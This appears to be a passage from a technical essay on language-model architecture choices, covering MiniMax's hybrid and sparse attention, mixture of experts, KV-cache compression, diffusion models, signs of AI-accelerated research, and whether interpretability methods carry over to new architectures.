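The hybrid's loss starts lower but falls more slowly, so its lead shrinks as compute grows. If C is in petaflop-days (8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP each), the unit that fits the model sizes, the hybrid's loss is 4.7% lower at C = 100 and the curves cross at about 7×10²⁷ FLOP. To use that much compute, a model with 45.9 billion active parameters would have to train on roughly 25,000 trillion tokens. The fit is too rough to place the crossing precisely, but MiniMax had no reason from these curves to expect trouble at the size it planned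 to build.

The benchmark results were also encouraging. In a 28-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on a trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 32.2 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, against 28.2 for full attention. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 6.8 against 4.6. Both models failed nearly all the MATH problems, so that test could hardly have revealed a weakness in difficult reasoning.

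MiniMax saw signs that small training runs were a poor guide to larger ones. Its usual scaling laws, fitted to models with up to 1.2 billion active parameters, became less reliable at 9.3 billion, so it had to devise a new formula. It also had to rebuild its training and serving software because the existing frameworks were designed for softmax attention.

In June 2025 the company turned the hybrid into a reasoning model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the model used about a quarter as much compute as DeepSeek R1 to write 100,000 tokens, and that its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 chips, which cost $534,700 to rent. Using less compute for long outputs was the promised benefit, since quadratic attention uses the most compute on long reasoning.

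MiniMax had to fix several problems during training. At first the rewards stopped rising because the programs used for writing answers and for training gave the same tokens different probabilities, with a correlation of only about 0.9. MiniMax traced most of the error to very large numbers in the output head, the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for each token. Computing that step in 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99.

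The optimizer also needed special settings. Most gradients, the values used to calculate how much to change each weight, were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. The optimizer divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant. The usual constant, 10⁻⁸, would have shrunk these updates to about a millionth of their intended size, so MiniMax lowered it to 10⁻¹⁵. Training could also become unstable when engineers lengthened the training texts too quickly, which MiniMax attributed to the different fade rates in early and late layers.

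Only that last problem clearly comes from linear attention. The mismatch involved the output head, which every transformer has. MiniMax hadn't seen it in smaller models with softmax attention, but those models also lacked experts, so the comparison doesn't show whether linear attention caused the mismatch.

### Why M2 returned to full attention

MiniMax's next model, M2, came out in October 2025 with full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led its pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025). *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a later technical report, includes some of the measurements.

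The main reason was quality. The hybrid had matched full attention on the tests people used at the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. The team designed substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun didn't trust the result, because nobody knew whether those tests would still reflect real performance in an even larger model, or what other weaknesses they missed. Finding out would have taken a great deal of compute, which Sun called ironic because efficient attention is meant to save compute.

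MiniMax hasn't explained what caused the deficits. One possible cause is that multi-hop questions require lookups that depend on the results of earlier ones, and the hybrid had only ten layers that could look anything up in the text.

The second reason was software. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the input reaches a few thousand tokens, but Sun wrote that in practice many linear designs are limited by memory access even during training. Serving them also raised problems with low-precision storage of the state, prefix caching and speculative decoding. He thought all of these problems were solvable. He also cited the precision trouble in M1's reinforcement learning as a problem that appears only at scale.

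MiniMax made M2 cheap to run without linear attention by using only 9.8 billion parameters per token, less than a quarter as many as its hybrid predecessor. M2 also accepts at most 192,000 tokens, down from a million. Both changes left the company with less to gain from linear attention.

MiniMax also tried a hybrid of full attention and sliding windows, in which some of the attention covers only recent tokens. The team took a model that had already trained with full attention, changed its attention and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives these scores:

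| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a language learned from the prompt (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software, after fine-tuning (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
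| Telecom customer service, after fine-tuning (τ²-bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Retail customer service, after fine-tuning (τ²-bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

A lab that looked only at the first three rows would have found no difference. The model did worse mainly on tasks that required it to use a long text, and even among these, scores on some agent tasks improved.

Sun blamed the conversion, because heads that search the whole text form early in pretraining and later training can hardly change them. Engineers could leave these heads with full attention, but he thought it nearly impossible to find them all. This makes the experiment a weak test of sliding windows in general. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid with sliding windows that matched or beat full attention. A learned adjustment called an attention sink lets its heads assign little or no attention when nothing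 in their range is useful. Sun denied that sinks were the problem in M2.

The numbers also don't cover Lightning Attention. MiniMax dropped linear attention mainly because of multi-hop deficits, but it has published no scores for them, so outsiders have to trust its account. The account is credible because it embarrassed MiniMax, which had promoted the hybrid only months earlier.

MiniMax's reversal also concerns only one design, so it doesn't show that linear attention fails at scale. MiniMax had built its hybrid from an older kind of linear layer, with one full-attention layer in eight. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) replaced only the attention in small Llama 2 models and found that Mamba-2, a newer kind, came much closer to softmax than plain linear attention did. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has newer linear layers than MiniMax's hybrid and a larger share of full attention.

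This case supports unpredictability more strongly than the other proposed reasons that labs rarely adopt new architectures. MiniMax carefully tested several model sizes, fitted curves and ran a range of benchmarks, and the results still misled it. Immature software made the hybrid less attractive but had not stopped the company from releasing two models.

### Sparse attention in M3 and M4

MiniMax gave up full attention again in mid-2026. Its M3 model has about 428 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3*. In the launch post, MiniMax called quadratic growth an "inherent flaw" of full attention and said complex agent tasks required longer texts. M3 accepts up to a million tokens.

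Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe the new method. Sun is one of the co-authors. For each new token, a layer does the following:

1. It divides the text so far into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. It compares a small index query with an index key for every earlier token.
3. It gives each block the score of its best token.
4. It selects 16 blocks, always including the current one.
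5. It runs ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them.

Each group of query heads selects its own blocks. The layer still stores every key and value, so a fact from the beginning of the text remains available in full, which a fixed-size state can't guarantee. However, the index may fail to select the relevant block.

Selection is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training signal can't pass through it. The team instead trains the index to imitate the main attention's weights. The model runs full attention for the first 40 billion tokens of training, to prevent a nearly random index from determining what the model attends to.

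The method is still quadratic, because the index covers every earlier token. For a text of N tokens in the test model, full attention takes 16,384N² operations per layer. If the index vectors have 128 numbers each, sparse attention takes 512N² for the index and about 67 million × N for the rest. At 1,048,576 tokens, this gives the 28.4-fold saving that Lai and colleagues report. The saving can't exceed 32-fold, however long the text gets. Linear attention has no such limit, so MiniMax gave up some potential savings for better recall.

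The team compared the two methods in a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The loss curves were nearly identical. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU and 66.6 on BBH, while the other model scored 67.0 and 67.7. The sparse model was also slightly better at finding facts in texts of 32,000 tokens. On Nvidia's H800 chips, it processed a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast as the other model and generated tokens 7.6 times as fast.

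Conversion worked this time. The team switched a full-attention model to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens of training, then trained it on another 400 billion. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.12 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.00 for full attention. It lost about two points on a test of ranking and using retrieved documents, and the team acknowledges that a gap in long-text retrieval remains. Conversion probably went better this time because attention heads that search the whole text can still do so with sparse attention, while a sliding window cuts them off. In a smaller test with equal compute, sliding windows also predicted text from agent tasks worse than sparse attention did.

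MiniMax's software problems were smaller too, largely because of the design it chose. Lai and colleagues say they kept softmax to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, supported M3 from the first day, with both prefix caching and speculative decoding. This is strong evidence for lock-in, because a lab that wanted to leave full attention chose a replacement partly because it fitted the tools built for full attention.

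Other labs made the same choice. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists sparse-attention releases from Alibaba's Qwen team and LongCat, and DeepSeek had published its own version earlier.

M3 still stored every key and value, which takes a lot of memory. MiniMax addressed this in M4, released on 3 December 2026, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses a revised form of sparse attention in all 68 attention layers. MiniMax says the new version needs a quarter of the KV cache per token. The server keeps most of that cache on solid-state drives and predicts which blocks it will need, so that they arrive in time. The company gives the shortage of fast memory chips in China as a reason for the design.

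M4 is close in size to Kimi K3, so two Chinese labs have now moved away from full attention in different ways at nearly three trillion parameters. MiniMax claims that M4 on Huawei chips has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. The models, chips and software all differ, so the comparison can't show which kind of attention is better.

Some caution about sparse attention is reasonable because MiniMax has announced parity with full attention before. The new comparison used a larger model and three times as many tokens, and it included long texts and agent tasks, but it reused some benchmarks that had failed to show the earlier deficits. M4 is more encouraging, because MiniMax extended the method after using it in a flagship model. But the company also built two models with Lightning Attention before abandoning it.

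### Failures that stay private

Outsiders first learned of M2's sliding-window experiment from code in the public release. Sun wrote that MiniMax had left the code there by mistake and that people asked why the final model didn't use it. The experiment's scores came out seven months later. Closed labs release neither code nor weights, so their abandoned experiments rarely become public this way.

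Unpublished failures bias the record. Suppose five labs try a design, four fail and don't publish, and the fifth succeeds and publishes. The four may have good evidence against the design, or at least against their own version of it, but outsiders see one success in one attempt and may conclude that the other labs were too timid to try. When a design seems never to have had a fair test, outsiders can say only that nobody has published one.

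Secrecy also hides successes. *MiniMax-M1* mentions that Tencent had used Mamba layers in its reasoning model Hunyuan-T1 but had disclosed few details. A company in that position could later go back to full attention without telling anyone, and other labs might then use their own compute to repeat the experiment.

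## Changes that were adopted, and how

Labs have dropped many designs since 2017, but they have also changed the transformer a good deal. Unlike GPT-2, DeepSeek V4 (released in April 2026) has experts instead of single feed-forward networks, a compressed KV cache, attention that covers only part of the text, and several parallel residual streams.

### Mixture of experts

The idea of training several specialised networks, with a gate that chooses among them, dates from 1991. In early 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used it in language models with up to 137 billion parameters. The layers around the specialised networks were LSTMs, because the transformer didn't exist yet.

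The router holds a learned vector eᵢ for each expert. It scores each expert by multiplying eᵢ with the token's vector x, keeps the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights gᵢ come from the scores. A model can therefore store far more information without doing more computation per token.

The main difficulty is keeping the experts equally busy. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more. The experts sit on different chips, and all the chips must wait for the busiest one. Early models added to the training loss a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes predictions worse. DeepSeek V3 instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when choosing experts, but leaves that number out of the weights gᵢ. After each training step, the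 software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

DeepSeek also made the experts smaller and more numerous. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If engineers split each expert into four and the router picks 8 of 64, the computation stays the same but there are about 4.4 billion combinations. One expert in V3 processes every token, so the others probably don't all have to learn the same common patterns, as Raschka explains. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick kept the older style, with two active experts of width 8,192, while V3 has nine of width 2,048.

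Mixture-of-experts models took most of a decade to be widely adopted. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, and Google reported that the design pretrained up to seven times as fast as an ordinary transformer using the same compute per token. Outside Google, the turning point was probably Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023. It used 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token and matched or beat Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model on most tests. DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture-of-experts model, followed a year later.

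Mixture of experts also needs heavy traffic to run efficiently. V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so each expert gets one token in 32 on average. To use each expert's weights 300 times every time they are fetched from memory, a server must process about 9,600 tokens at once, compared with 300 for an ordinary model. Few companies had that many users before ChatGPT, which may be another reason the design spread late.

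### Smaller KV caches

Shazeer proposed in 2019 that all the query heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. This saved memory but reduced quality somewhat. Google researchers proposed grouped-query attention as a compromise in 2023, and showed that a lab could convert an existing model to it with about 5% of the model's original pretraining compute. Meta used the method in the largest Llama 2 model the same year.

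OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes open-weight models in which each layer has 64 query heads of dimension 64 but only 8 key-value heads. Each layer therefore stores 1,024 numbers per token, instead of the 8,192 it would need if every query head had its own keys and values.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves more. For each token, a layer computes one short vector c and stores that instead of the keys and values. Head i could rebuild its key as Uᵢc, where Uᵢ is a learned matrix, but it doesn't have to, because

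qᵢᵀ(Uᵢc) = (Uᵢᵀqᵢ)ᵀc

The server multiplies the query by Uᵢᵀ once and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. This would not work with the usual way of marking positions, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, because the matrix between q and c would then differ for every stored token. DeepSeek therefore stores the position in a separate short key that all heads share.

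In V3 the two vectors have 512 and 64 numbers. Separate keys and values for its 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers per layer, about 57 times as many. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the cache for a 128,000-token text takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

The evidence on quality is less consistent. Raschka notes that the papers on grouped-query attention and Llama 2 found almost no loss in quality compared with full multi-head attention. In DeepSeek's own tests, grouped-query attention did clearly worse than full multi-head attention, while latent attention did slightly better. DeepSeek had an interest in that result, but it also trusted it enough to use latent attention in its next flagship model. Moonshot later adopted latent attention too.

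Google gradually shrank the cache in a different way. In Gemma 2, half the layers read only the latest 4,096 tokens, and Gemma 3 uses a stronger version of this scheme. At 128,000 tokens, Gemma 2's scheme would need about 52% of the full cache and Gemma 3's about 17%.

### DeepSeek's sparse attention

DeepSeek introduced its sparse attention in September 2025 with an experimental model, V3.2-Exp. A small extra component, the indexer, decides which earlier tokens the main attention will read. It gives an earlier token s the following score for the current token t:

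I(t,s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ·kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, each with a query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ, and all heads share one key kₛ per token. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. DeepSeek's method picks single tokens, while MiniMax's later method picks whole blocks, which are easier for a chip to fetch.

The indexer must still score every earlier token, but with 64 heads of 128 numbers, it needs only 8,192 multiplications for each one. The main attention needs about 139,000 when it works directly on the compressed vectors. At 128,000 tokens, the indexer and the sparse attention together use about a thirteenth of the multiplications of full attention, and the reduction can't exceed about 17-fold at any length.

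DeepSeek added all this to a finished model. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate where the existing attention looked. Then it switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The scores barely changed:

| Test | V3.1-Terminus (full attention) | V3.2-Exp (sparse) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
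| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 38.5 | 40.1 |

DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half the same day. Equal benchmark scores deserve some suspicion after MiniMax's experience, but DeepSeek kept sparse attention in V4 and extended it by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens before the indexer searches them. DeepSeek says that at a million tokens of context, the larger version of V4 needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs.

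### Hybrids

Hybrids returned within months of MiniMax's retreat, with better linear layers. In a basic linear-attention layer, new entries pile up on top of old ones. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Alibaba's Qwen hybrids, first removes what the state already holds under the new key:

Sₜ = aₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, aₜ fades old entries, and βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how fully the new entry replaces the old one. Suppose the key has length 1. If the model looks up kₜ right after this update, it gets

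Sₜᵀkₜ = aₜ(1 − βₜ)Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ + βₜvₜ

When βₜ = 1, the result is exactly vₜ, and the old value under that key is erased. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, also gives each row of the state its own decay rate. These models still need some full attention for exact recall.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Cheaper layer | Share of full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
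| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 32 billion | Mamba-2 | about 1 in 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 |

(The last column counts only layers that pass information between tokens.)

Some of the advertised gains come from other changes. Alibaba said Qwen3-Next took less than a tenth of the training compute of Qwen3-32B, but it uses only 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for the older model. Mixture of experts accounts for most of the reduction in compute.

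Moonshot's comparison is cleaner because it trained Kimi Linear and a full-attention model with the same recipe on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid, Kimi Linear, did better. From fitted scaling curves, Moonshot estimated that training it was only about 1.16 times as efficient. By the rule that a gain must exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance of failure, that would justify the switch only if p was below 14%. The main benefit is in serving, since the hybrid's cache is 75% smaller and it generated tokens up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. Moonshot also tested different mixtures and found that models with seven linear layers for each full-attention layer, the ratio MiniMax had used, predicted unseen text less accurately than models with three.

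### Several residual streams

In a standard transformer, everything one layer passes to a later one must fit into a single vector per token. Hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers proposed in 2024, give each token several vectors, usually four. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of these vectors as input, computes as usual, and adds its output back to each vector with a different weight. A small matrix also mixes the vectors at every layer.

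That matrix caused trouble in large models. If it enlarges a signal by 10% per layer, the signal grows about 300-fold over 60 layers. In a 27-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek measured amplification of up to about 3,000-fold, and training became unstable around step 12,000. Its remedy, published at the end of 2025, forces the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one. Such a matrix can only average the streams, and the product of many such matrices has the same property. With this constraint, the largest amplification fell to about 1.6-fold.

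The constrained version scored 51.0 on the reasoning test BBH, compared with 43.8 for a single stream, and added 6.7% to training time. DeepSeek then used it in V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The idea went from a paper to a flagship model in about a year and a half, even though it alters the residual stream that many interpretability methods analyze.

### What the adopted changes share

Most of these changes relieve a bottleneck that labs could already measure, such as the size of the cache or the compute needed to use every weight for every token. Hyper-connections fit this pattern less well, because they make training slightly slower and address a limit that was mostly a suspicion before people tested it.

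Labs could also introduce most of these changes gradually or late in training. They converted finished models to grouped-query and sparse attention, and Google moved to local attention over two model generations. This makes failure less damaging, because a lab that dislikes the result still has the model it started from. Mixture of experts usually requires training a new model from scratch, which may help explain why labs took so long to adopt it.

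All of the adopted changes run mostly as large matrix multiplications. Some became practical only after somebody reworked them to suit the chips, as Dao and Gu did with Mamba-2.

A pattern among successful changes is easy to find after the fact, and some unsuccessful changes fit this one too. Local attention relieves a known bottleneck and can be mixed in at any ratio, yet Mistral, which had used it in earlier models, seems to have dropped it in Mistral Small 3.1. Raschka speculates that the company wanted fast responses and that ordinary attention had better-optimised code. MiniMax's first hybrid also fitted the pattern, but the company abandoned it. These traits make a change easy for a lab to try, but the change also has to preserve quality on hard tasks.

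### Text diffusion as a test

Text diffusion relieves a well-known bottleneck, the need to fetch the weights again for every token. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To generate text, the model starts with a block of hidden tokens, predicts all of them, keeps the ones it is most confident about and repeats the process for the rest.

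Diffusion language models are fast in practice. In 2025, Inception, a start-up founded by Stanford researchers, reported that the smaller version of its Mercury Coder generated 1,109 tokens a second on an H100. Google reported 1,479 tokens a second for Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model. Inception's Mercury 2, released in February 2026, reasons before it answers and generates about 1,000 tokens a second on newer Nvidia chips.

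Diffusion language models have come closer to the quality of ordinary models in code than elsewhere. In Google's own comparison, Gemini Diffusion scored 89.6 on the coding benchmark HumanEval, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small ordinary model, scored 90.2. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Gemini Diffusion scored 40.4 and Flash-Lite scored 56.5.

Part of the problem is that the model predicts each token in a pass independently of the others. Suppose two hidden positions are equally likely to hold "New York" or "Los Angeles". The model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. If it fills both at once, half the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York". It can avoid this by filling in fewer tokens per pass, but that is slower.

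Diffusion also suits a busy server less well than a single user. A model that writes a block of 32 tokens in 10 passes reads its weights 10 times instead of 32, but it computes each position 10 times instead of once. When a server already has enough users to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, the extra computation slows it down, and reading the weights less often doesn't compensate. Reinforcement learning is harder too, because training requires the probability of a whole answer, which is hard to compute when a diffusion model can reach the same answer by filling in tokens in many different orders.

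Labs can at least convert existing models to diffusion. In late 2025, China's Ant Group turned an ordinary mixture-of-experts model into LLaDA 2.0, a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters. Diffusion therefore passes the conversion test and half of the hardware test, but no flagship model uses it yet. It helps most where speed for one user matters more than cost or difficult reasoning, which is a narrower market than the one for long texts.

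### Why open-weight labs seem bolder

Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from companies that publish their weights, many of them Chinese and short of advanced chips. That shortage is one likely motive for adopting changes. The American start-up Magic writes in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it doesn't have 100,000 chips, so "there's only one way: algorithmic efficiency". Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4's larger base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, or roughly $500,000 worth of chip time. The savings may have come from training data or settings as well as architecture, so this figure alone isn't evidence for a new design.

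Chip scarcity can't be the only reason for building hybrids, because Nvidia builds them too and has all the chips it wants. Price competition probably also matters. Any hosting company can serve an open model, so a design that costs less to run helps the model spread.

What labs choose to publish explains at least some of the apparent difference. Closed labs keep their methods secret and say so. Anthropic let the evaluation organisation METR study its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster, and a better architecture would be such a detail.

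The few designs that closed labs have disclosed suggest that they adopt the same changes as open labs, at least the older ones. OpenAI's open models use mixture of experts, grouped-query attention and attention sinks. None of the disclosed designs is a hybrid, but they date from 2025 or earlier, before hybrids reached the top of the open leaderboards. Closed labs are probably somewhat more cautious than open ones, but we can't tell from the public record by how much.

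### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

If AI systems take over much of the research, the cost of trying new designs could fall sharply. In November 2026 OpenAI published data that some people read as a sign that this has begun. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs use this measure to set shared safety standards.

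*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, which OpenAI measured on unseen text from its own code base. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Loss here is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so the typical probability used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

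The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The old slope is also unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve with GPT-5.3.

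He also worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, the loss per token rises by 11% even though the model predicts the text equally well. Such a change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later drop look steeper.

Another objection is that OpenAI measured loss only on code, and recent models train on more of it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) measured loss on code, web text and a mixture of other data for the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models. The three losses correlated strongly, so the choice of text probably matters little, at least for open models.

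Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two labs used different data, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

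A rival explanation does not require AIs to have contributed to the research. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The curve bends around March 2026, with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months then passed before the pretraining run behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again. On this account, human research had accumulated and reached the models at the same time as a lot of unused compute. The user calls this the null hypothesis to beat, but does not claim that it is certainly true.

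This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as an AI-driven speed-up. It explains why OpenAI's curve was flat before it bent, and why Anthropic's bends less. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would help, because the new models would lie on the old curve if OpenAI had simply trained larger ones, and below it if the methods had improved.

None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic adopted a new architecture. Better data, a better optimizer or a larger mixture of experts would also lower the loss. Raschka expects some of the gains to come from routine work such as choosing how much code to train on.

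### What AI researchers have contributed so far

METR's study of Anthropic addresses AI's contribution more directly. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

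Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He models research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI and compute means the chips available for experiments. If AI made labour ten times as productive and compute stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. He argues that Anthropic would have bought more compute to keep its faster researchers supplied, and that this compute accounts for part of the acceleration.

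The same limit applies even more to new architectures. Agents can produce thousands of ideas, but MiniMax's hybrid showed that tests on small models can miss a serious weakness, so a promising replacement for attention still needs large and expensive tests. Davidson argues that if AI speeds up research much faster than companies can add chips, designs whose benefit grows with scale won't get the larger runs in which they would help most. He guesses that this effect is small. In his invented example, a year's new methods look about 3 times as efficient when compute grows as usual and 2.5 times when it doesn't.

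The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows what agents were contributing in early 2026. Contestants race to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent tuned the training across several chips and the gates on skip connections. Two others improved kernels. The fourth adjusted the learning rate and the length of the training texts, and discovered that a setting had had no effect in the compiled program for months. People contributed the most original ideas, including the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot later used in Kimi K2, and a new form of attention that pairs heads.

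But most of the human records were routine too. One gained 30% by switching to a new software library for attention. Four entries are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas, and the record leaves out failed attempts by both humans and agents. The count also ended before the much stronger models of late 2026 came out.

Automated searches for architectures have so far mostly produced components rather than whole architectures. Google's Primer, found by an evolutionary search in 2021, included a simple new activation function, the squared ReLU, which Nvidia now uses in its Nemotron models. In 2025 a Chinese team's automated system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments and reported 106 linear-attention designs that beat its baselines, but the models were far too small to show whether the designs would work at scale. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron used a more practical search, which started from a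 trained transformer, kept its feed-forward weights fixed, and looked for the few layers that needed full attention. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model generated text up to 54 times as fast as comparable models on long inputs.

AI may help new architectures more through engineering than through invention. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests code, sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by 23%. Missing kernels and badly tuned settings are among the main reasons new designs start at a disadvantage, and agents are good at writing kernels and tuning settings. If a week of agent time can replace a year of software development, a lab has much less reason to wait for a rival to go first. But the same agents will also keep improving the transformer, so a successor will have to outperform a better transformer than today's.

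## Which interpretability and safety methods carry over to other architectures

One argument for architectural conservatism is that it helps safety. Safety research takes years, and its results may depend on the architecture that researchers studied. If labs replace that architecture, researchers may have to start again while the new models are already in use, instead of building on earlier results.

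Interpretability research has been slow. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, researchers could extract readable features from models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024, seven years after the transformer appeared.

It is unclear how much interpretability results depend on the transformer architecture. Most current methods come from work on transformers, but Barez and colleagues trace the study of circuits, groups of parts that carry out a task together, to image-recognition networks without attention, so this approach has already carried over from one architecture to another. They also warn that the benefit to safety is "largely untested", which makes it hard to say how much of that benefit a new architecture would sacrifice.

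"Carrying over" can mean three things. A method carries over if the same procedure gives correct and useful results on the new architecture. A finding carries over if something researchers learned about one model, such as which layers recall facts, is also true of a model with the new architecture. Software carries over if the existing code runs with little change. A method can carry over even if every finding has to be checked again and half the code rewritten.

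### What the methods need

| Method | What it does | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's vectors | Vectors to read |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilds each vector from a few of many thousands of learned features | Vectors to read |
| Steering | Adds a vector linked to some behaviour while the model runs | Vectors to change |
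| Activation patching | Copies a vector from one run into another and measures how the answer changes | Vectors to change |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | Turn a middle layer's vector into next-token probabilities | Layers that add to a shared stream |
| Direct logit attribution | Splits a token's final score into one part per layer | Layers that add to a shared stream |
| Attention knock-out | Stops one token from drawing information from another | Separate attention weights for each pair of tokens |

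Every neural network has vectors that researchers can read and change, so the first four methods should be the easiest to carry over to other architectures. Attention knock-out is the least likely to carry over, because a recurrent layer has no separate weight for each pair of tokens.

Direct logit attribution shows why a single residual stream is so convenient. If we leave out the last normalisation step, the model scores a possible next token by multiplying the final state of the stream by a vector u that belongs to the token. With r₀ for the stream's starting vector and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the layers' outputs, this gives

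score = u·r₀ + u·Δ₁ + u·Δ₂ + …

Each term is one layer's direct contribution. In a model with several residual streams, such as DeepSeek V4, each layer's output is multiplied by some number on its way to the end. If the model adds up its streams there, the score becomes

score = c₀(u·r₀) + c₁(u·Δ₁) + c₂(u·Δ₂) + …

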